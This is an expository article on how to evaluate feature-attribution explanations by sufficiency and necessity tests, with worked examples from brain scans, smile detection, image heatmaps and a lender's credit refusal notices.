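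A linear model behaved similarly at these lengths, and at nine features its best sets barely changed until α passed 0.8. With a fixed baseline, a linear model would have the same best set at every α. The sets changed here because the features were correlated and the researchers drew the missing ones from their distribution given the features that remained. A kept feature could thus supply information about a missing one, which made the score non-additive even though the model was linear. The shift in the best sets therefore depends on the data and the removal method as much as on the model.

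The clearest argument for testing necessity comes from brain scans. The researchers explained a network that detects haemorrhages, using a dataset of 752,803 scans. They adjusted a mask over each image for 1,000 steps to minimize the combined loss, with penalties for large or ragged masks, and replaced removed pixels with pixels from the average image. In the scans they show, the sufficient masks covered one or two haemorrhages but never all of them, while the necessary masks covered at least part of every one. In one patient, the sufficient mask marked only the bleeding in the left frontal lobe, and the necessary mask marked both lobes.

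At α = 0.5, the combined masks looked almost identical to the necessary ones. Theorem 4.1 explains this, because when one set contains another, their union is the larger set. So on these scans the combination added little to a necessity search, though nobody could have known that beforehand.

The baseline also affects what "necessary" means here. With all the marked regions hidden in that patient's scan, the network still gave a score of about 0.64, because that is its score for the average image. At a cut-off of 0.5, it would still report a haemorrhage. The regions are necessary in the sense that the rest of the scan contains no more information for the network than an average image does. A clinician could easily take "necessary" to mean that the network would not report a haemorrhage without them.

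On 20 scans, the team also tested Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, Guided Grad-CAM and h-Shap, a method that computes Shapley values for progressively smaller image regions. Many of these methods found sufficient sets at low thresholds, but none found necessary ones. This would be expected if standard methods pick out the strongest evidence and miss weaker copies of it. However, the comparison favored the team's own masks, which were fitted to the same scores used to compare the methods.

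The last experiment used 30,000 celebrity photographs and a classifier that detects smiles with about 94% accuracy. The researchers trained one network to produce sufficient masks and another to produce necessary ones, and compared the masks on 100 smiling faces. The sufficient masks covered only the mouth, while the necessary masks also covered other areas, mainly the dimples and eyes. A generative model filled in the masked area and left the rest of the image unchanged. It kept producing smiles with the sufficient masks, because the rest of the face already implied one, but half of the new faces had no smile with the necessary masks.

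The necessary masks were also more sufficient than the masks trained for sufficiency. The necessary masks were slightly larger, which may entirely explain the difference, since longer rationales are usually more sufficient.

### Scoring the two properties as one event

A weighted average of the two scores gives a rationale credit for passing only one of the tests. *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score called FANS that is high mainly when a rationale passes both. FANS builds on Pearl's probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, with the perturbation of some features as the cause and a change in the prediction as the effect.

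Let A be the event that we disturb the features in R, and B the event that the prediction then changes by more than a threshold. Let A′ be the event that we disturb all the other features instead, and B′ the event that the prediction stays within the threshold. The score estimates

PN = P(B′ would occur under A′ | A, B)

PS = P(B would occur under A | A′, B′)

PNS = PN · P(A, B) + PS · P(A′, B′)

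For PN, we take cases in which disturbing R changed the prediction and check whether disturbing the other features would have left it unchanged. For PS, we take cases in which disturbing the other features left the prediction unchanged and check whether disturbing R would have changed it. The terms can mislead, because "sufficient" here means that disturbing R is enough to change the prediction, which is what a necessity test checks. Still, each term of PNS involves both removing R and removing everything else.

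For the lender's one applicant, with every feature in the chosen set disturbed at once, the formula gives {1, 2} a score of 0 because disturbing that pair doesn't change the prediction. It also gives {1, 3} a 0, because disturbing the other pair changes the prediction too. Only a set such as {1, 2, 3} gets the full score. This rule is stricter than a weighted average, but it also gives 0 to the salary alone, which fails both tests, so the score can't distinguish an explanation that passes one test from one that passes neither.

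The full method also samples other inputs that resemble the original on the relevant features, and it disturbs each chosen feature with probability one half. This helps when the usual baseline reveals nothing. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 if x₁ − x₂ is greater than 1, the input is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is all zeros. No combination of original and baseline values changes the output, so a removal test gives both x₁ and the irrelevant x₃ a score of zero. Sampling nearby inputs can distinguish them, because changing x₁ can change the output for some of those inputs.

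Chen and colleagues tested FANS on three image datasets and three graph datasets (networks of linked items). On the graphs, they tested necessity by removing the top features and sufficiency by keeping only those features, and measured how often the prediction changed in each test. On Citeseer, a network of scientific papers, removing the top features changed the prediction in 76% of cases, compared with 52% for the next best method. Keeping only the top features never changed the prediction on any of the three graph datasets, though several other methods matched that result on two of them.

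Dropping the PS term from the score made results much worse on the test of keeping features and only slightly worse on the test of removing them. Dropping the PN term made results much worse on the removal test, while those for keeping features stayed stable. Both terms therefore contributed to the results, which the researchers could see only because they reported the two tests separately.

One of the graph datasets has a known correct explanation, consisting of features that its designers planted. FANS recovered 58% of these features, behind two other methods at 62% and 60%, even though it had the best results on the removal tests for both sufficiency and necessity. However, the trained model may not rely on exactly the planted features.

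### Subtracting one curve from the other

For images, the usual combination is a subtraction. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff proposed the *symmetric relevance gain* (SRG) in 2024, after finding that the ranking of six attribution methods varied with the baseline. It is

SRG = area under the LeRF curve − area under the MoRF curve

With a shared baseline, the symmetric relevance gain (SRG) equals the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. A larger SRG is better. Reversing a ranking flips the sign of its SRG, and random rankings have an average SRG of zero.

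Subtracting one curve from the other can remove one kind of measurement error. At step k, exactly k features have been replaced on both curves. If replacement itself lowers the score by an amount that depends only on k, and not on which features are replaced, this error is the same on both curves and cancels. It may not cancel between SUFF and COMP for a short rationale, because SUFF replaces most of the input and COMP replaces little of it.

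SRG can't remove every effect of the baseline. Picard and colleagues tested it with more attribution methods and baselines, and found that the rankings still depended partly on the baseline. The additive model s = z₁ + z₂ shows how this can happen. With removed features set to zero, ranking feature 1 first gives an SRG of 0.800 − 0.600 = 0.2. With the blurred baseline of (0.8, 0.1), the same ranking gives 1.075 − 1.225 = −0.15. Ranking feature 2 first gives −0.2 with the zero baseline and 0.15 with the blurred one. The features' contributions depend on the baseline, and subtracting two curves that share a baseline doesn't remove that dependence.

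The subtraction also throws away information about the model. For a single rationale,

COMP(R) − SUFF(R) = s(R) − s(Rᶜ)

COMP(R) + SUFF(R) = T + J(R)

Readers can calculate the interaction term J from T and the two scores, but not from the difference between the scores alone. This doesn't matter for an additive model, where J is zero.

In the lender example, the insertion and deletion areas are equal for every order of the features (both 0.625 or both 0.375), so all 24 orders have an SRG of zero. The SRG therefore can't distinguish any explanation of this model from a random one. The separate areas do show whether an order starts with a sufficient pair or a necessary one.

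### Methods trained on the metrics

A combined score is also a convenient training target, and some attribution methods now optimize insertion and deletion directly. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) trained a network called AHA to produce heatmaps for an image classifier by minimizing the deletion area minus the insertion area, with equal weights.

Ordinary training can't do this because both areas depend on the order of the pixels, and a small change in a pixel's value usually leaves that order unchanged but occasionally flips it. During training, AHA replaces the strict ranking with a soft one, in which a region can belong partly to the top k. The researchers ranked blocks of pixels instead of single pixels because a network free to alter individual pixels could learn patterns that exploit the classifier's weaknesses. They also varied the size and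 position of the blocks.

The evaluation of AHA used 50,000 ImageNet photographs and averaged the results over black, grey and blurred baselines. AHA was compared mainly with TIS, which removes groups of patches from a vision transformer and observes the output. The refined version of AHA is trained for three more steps on the image it explains.

| Classifier | Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
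|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 0.496 |
| ViT-B/16 | AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.473 |
| ViT-B/16 | AHA, refined | 0.122 | 0.649 | 0.527 |
| ViT-B/32 | TIS | 0.170 | 0.609 | 0.439 |
| ViT-B/32 | AHA | 0.147 | 0.565 | 0.418 |
| ViT-B/32 | AHA, refined | 0.126 | 0.608 | 0.482 |

Unrefined AHA beats TIS on deletion but loses on insertion for both classifiers. TIS has the better combined score, so a reader who saw only that score would miss that AHA does better on deletion, the necessity test. On ViT-B/32, refined AHA clearly leads on the combined score, but the entire lead comes from deletion.

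A good score is weaker evidence for a method that was trained to optimize that score. The refined results show that three steps of optimization can improve the insertion and deletion scores on a given image. The new heatmap may still not explain the classifier any better, because the scores would also improve if the steps had exploited the way the classifier reacts to blanked-out regions. Schinagl and colleagues accept that the metrics are proxies and sensitive to the choice of baseline.

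The researchers therefore ran other tests. Two of these multiply the image by the heatmap, which dims the unimportant regions, and check whether the classifier stays confident. On ViT-B/16, TIS did better than refined AHA on both tests, and its average drop in confidence was 11.2%, compared with 12.5% for refined AHA. The researchers report that other metrics, including ROAD, support AHA. A fair comparison requires at least one test that none of the competing methods optimized, and combining insertion and deletion into one score leaves fewer such tests.

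### Faithfulness as an unfinished requirement

Shanklin and colleagues give a more basic reason for keeping the scores apart. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a highlight on its own doesn't. A highlighted phrase could mean that the prediction depends on the phrase, or that the phrase is enough to support it. COMP tests the first claim and SUFF tests the second. On this view, faithfulness is the single requirement that an explanation be accurate about the model's behaviour, whichever claim it makes.

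They break every metric into three components:

- The *comparison* is the set of altered inputs on which the evaluator runs the model.
- The *assessment* is the rule for judging the model's response to each of them.
- The *aggregation* is the rule for turning many judgements into one number.

In symbols, the faithfulness of an explanation e is

Faith(e) = 𝒜 [ℓ(ω)], with ω drawn from ν

where ν generates the comparisons, ℓ assesses each one and 𝒜 aggregates the results. For COMP, the only comparison is the input without the rationale, and the assessment is the fall in the score. For SUFF, the only comparison is the rationale alone, and the assessment is the same fall with its sign reversed, so that higher is better. Infidelity uses many random disturbances and assesses each by the squared error of the attribution's prediction. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight metrics in this form without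 changing how any of them ranks explanations. The scheme covers only tests that leave the model fixed, so it excludes retraining methods such as ROAR.

Merging SUFF and COMP requires an aggregation rule. The rule is well defined, but the merged score mixes two claims, and few explanations are meant to show, for example, that half of a highlight's merit comes from being sufficient and half from being necessary.

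### The case of a refused loan

Shanklin and colleagues use notices of credit refusal to show how a setting can narrow the options. In the United States, a lender that refuses an application must state the "principal reasons", and the official interpretation requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered. The notices have at least two purposes. They discourage discrimination by making lenders disclose their grounds, and they help applicants correct errors or improve their position.

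The procedure they examine comes from Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo. It groups related features into factors and compares the refused applicant with an approved one by computing a Shapley value for each factor. The approved applicant is the baseline, and the score is the log-odds of default, a rescaled version of the probability. The notice names the factors with the largest Shapley values.

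It is fairly clear that the reference applicant should represent the standard for approval, because the notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it. One of the regulator's examples compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Applicants also learn more from a comparison with someone who only just qualified than with someone who qualified easily. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature.

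The setting doesn't determine how to treat interactions. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. A missed payment raises them by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, each independently. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the interacting factors, so a notice limited to two reasons names the missed payment and the inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice would. If the credit use figure was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

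Computing SUFF and COMP for this example, with the reference applicant as the baseline, shows which test matches which purpose. T is 9.5.

| Reasons on the notice | SUFF (lower is better) | COMP (higher is better) | COMP minus SUFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, inquiries | 4 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Missed payment, credit use | 6.5 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Inquiries, credit use | 7 | 6.5 | −0.5 |
| Credit history, credit use | 5.5 | 4 | −1.5 |

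Credit history could replace credit use in the two middle rows without changing the numbers. The notice that the bank's procedure selects has the best SUFF score, and the notice with the best COMP score lists the missed payment and one of the interacting factors. The bank's notice also comes first when the notices are ranked by the difference between the two scores. In this example, that ranking is the same as the ranking by the sum of their Shapley values, so an evaluator who relied on the difference would confirm the bank's choice without seeing that another notice does better on necessity.

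Ranking factors by their individual effects isn't a good alternative. It would name credit history and credit use because correcting either one alone lowers the log-odds by 4, but correcting both also lowers them by only 4. Shanklin and colleagues also point out that if either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither factor gets any credit. They conclude that the goal of helping applicants counts against the Shapley ranking but doesn't provide a rule to replace it. A necessity test on whole notices avoids both problems in these examples, though it still depends on how many reasons the notice can hold.

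### Different claims or measurement error?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that their scheme reproduces SUFF and COMP exactly, so the two metrics differ mainly in the quantity they define, not in how well they estimate a shared one. Combining the scores would make sense if both were imperfect measurements of the same quantity, as when averaging the readings of two thermometers.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because an exact description of two procedures can't show whether they are meant to measure the same thing. A mercury thermometer measures the expansion of a liquid and an infrared one measures radiation. Described exactly, the two procedures define different quantities, but people use both to measure temperature.

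Their other argument is that a highlight has no definite meaning until someone gives it one. This argument is stronger, and the example of the lender with two routes supports it. Every score in that example is exact and nothing is out of distribution, yet the two tests still conflict. Better measurement therefore wouldn't bring the two scores together.

Measurement error still accounts for much of the disagreement between the two scores in some published benchmarks. On CIFAR-10, changing only how removed pixels were filled in raised the correlation between MoRF and LeRF rankings by about 0.6. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of replacement values may affect how accurately a score is measured in some settings and what the score means in others.

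Even when the two scores disagree because of error, combining them doesn't always help. In the four-token model that behaves erratically when only one token is left, COMP correctly ranks the first token above the second (0.4 against 0.2), and SUFF wrongly ranks it below (0.6 against 0.4, where lower is better). COMP minus SUFF is −0.2 for both tokens, so the combined score ties them. Averaging helps when errors are independent and of similar size. Here the errors all come from nearly empty inputs, so it is better to repair or discard the faulty test, which an evaluator can do only if the scores are reported separately.

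In 2021, Jacovi and Goldberg proposed another way to settle the matter. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the two called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" and suggested completing it with the causal story that people read into an explanation. The explanation has to pass a necessity test if readers take a highlighted phrase to mean "without this, the review would not have been negative", and a sufficiency test if they take it to mean "this alone is enough to make the review negative".

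This is compatible with their earlier view that human judgement has no place in a faithfulness test, because people determine only what the claim is and the model's behaviour determines whether it is true. It also stops a developer from choosing the claim after seeing the scores. But readers may disagree about what an explanation claims. An applicant may read a refusal notice as a list of things to fix, while a regulator may read it as the lender's full grounds. Laws and stated purposes can settle some of these cases, as they did for the reference applicant. Where they don't, the explanation could state its claim in words.

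Combining the two scores is reasonable in a search, where an algorithm needs a single number to optimize, but the resulting attribution should then be tested for both sufficiency and necessity. Combining them adds little to a published evaluation, because readers who have both scores can calculate any combination themselves but can't recover the two scores from a combination.

### Choosing a test by purpose

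An evaluator who has both scores can place a rationale in one of four groups. The examples come from the lender with two routes to approval.

| | High necessity | Low necessity |
|---|---|---|
| High sufficiency | The rationale supports the prediction alone, and the remaining features don't. Example: salary, low debts and guarantor. | The rationale is enough, but the remaining features also support the prediction, so the model has redundant evidence. Example: salary and low debts. |
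| Low sufficiency | The prediction depends on the rationale, but the rationale works only together with other features. Example: salary and guarantor. | The rationale has little effect in either test. It may be irrelevant, or too short to contain a complete piece of evidence. Example: salary alone. |

Someone who wants to find all the cues a model relies on, such as an auditor looking for a protected characteristic, should prioritize necessity. A rationale can pass a sufficiency test with only one of three haemorrhages, or with an innocent ground for refusal that is enough on its own. Even a rationale that passes both tests can be incomplete. The set of salary, low debts and guarantor passes both but omits the collateral, which the other route needs along with the guarantor. Finding every cue requires listing all the minimal sufficient sets, which for this lender are the two routes.

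Sufficiency is the score to use when someone wants a short, adequate reason. For example, a doctor who wants to confirm that a scan shows bleeding needs to see only one clear haemorrhage. An explanation that highlights one is acceptable even if its necessity is low, as long as nobody presents it as the complete evidence.

Advice on what to change should be tested for necessity, using replacement values that the person could realistically reach. If an applicant has two faults and either is enough for refusal, a notice that names only one of them passes a sufficiency test perfectly, but the applicant could correct that fault, apply again and still be refused.
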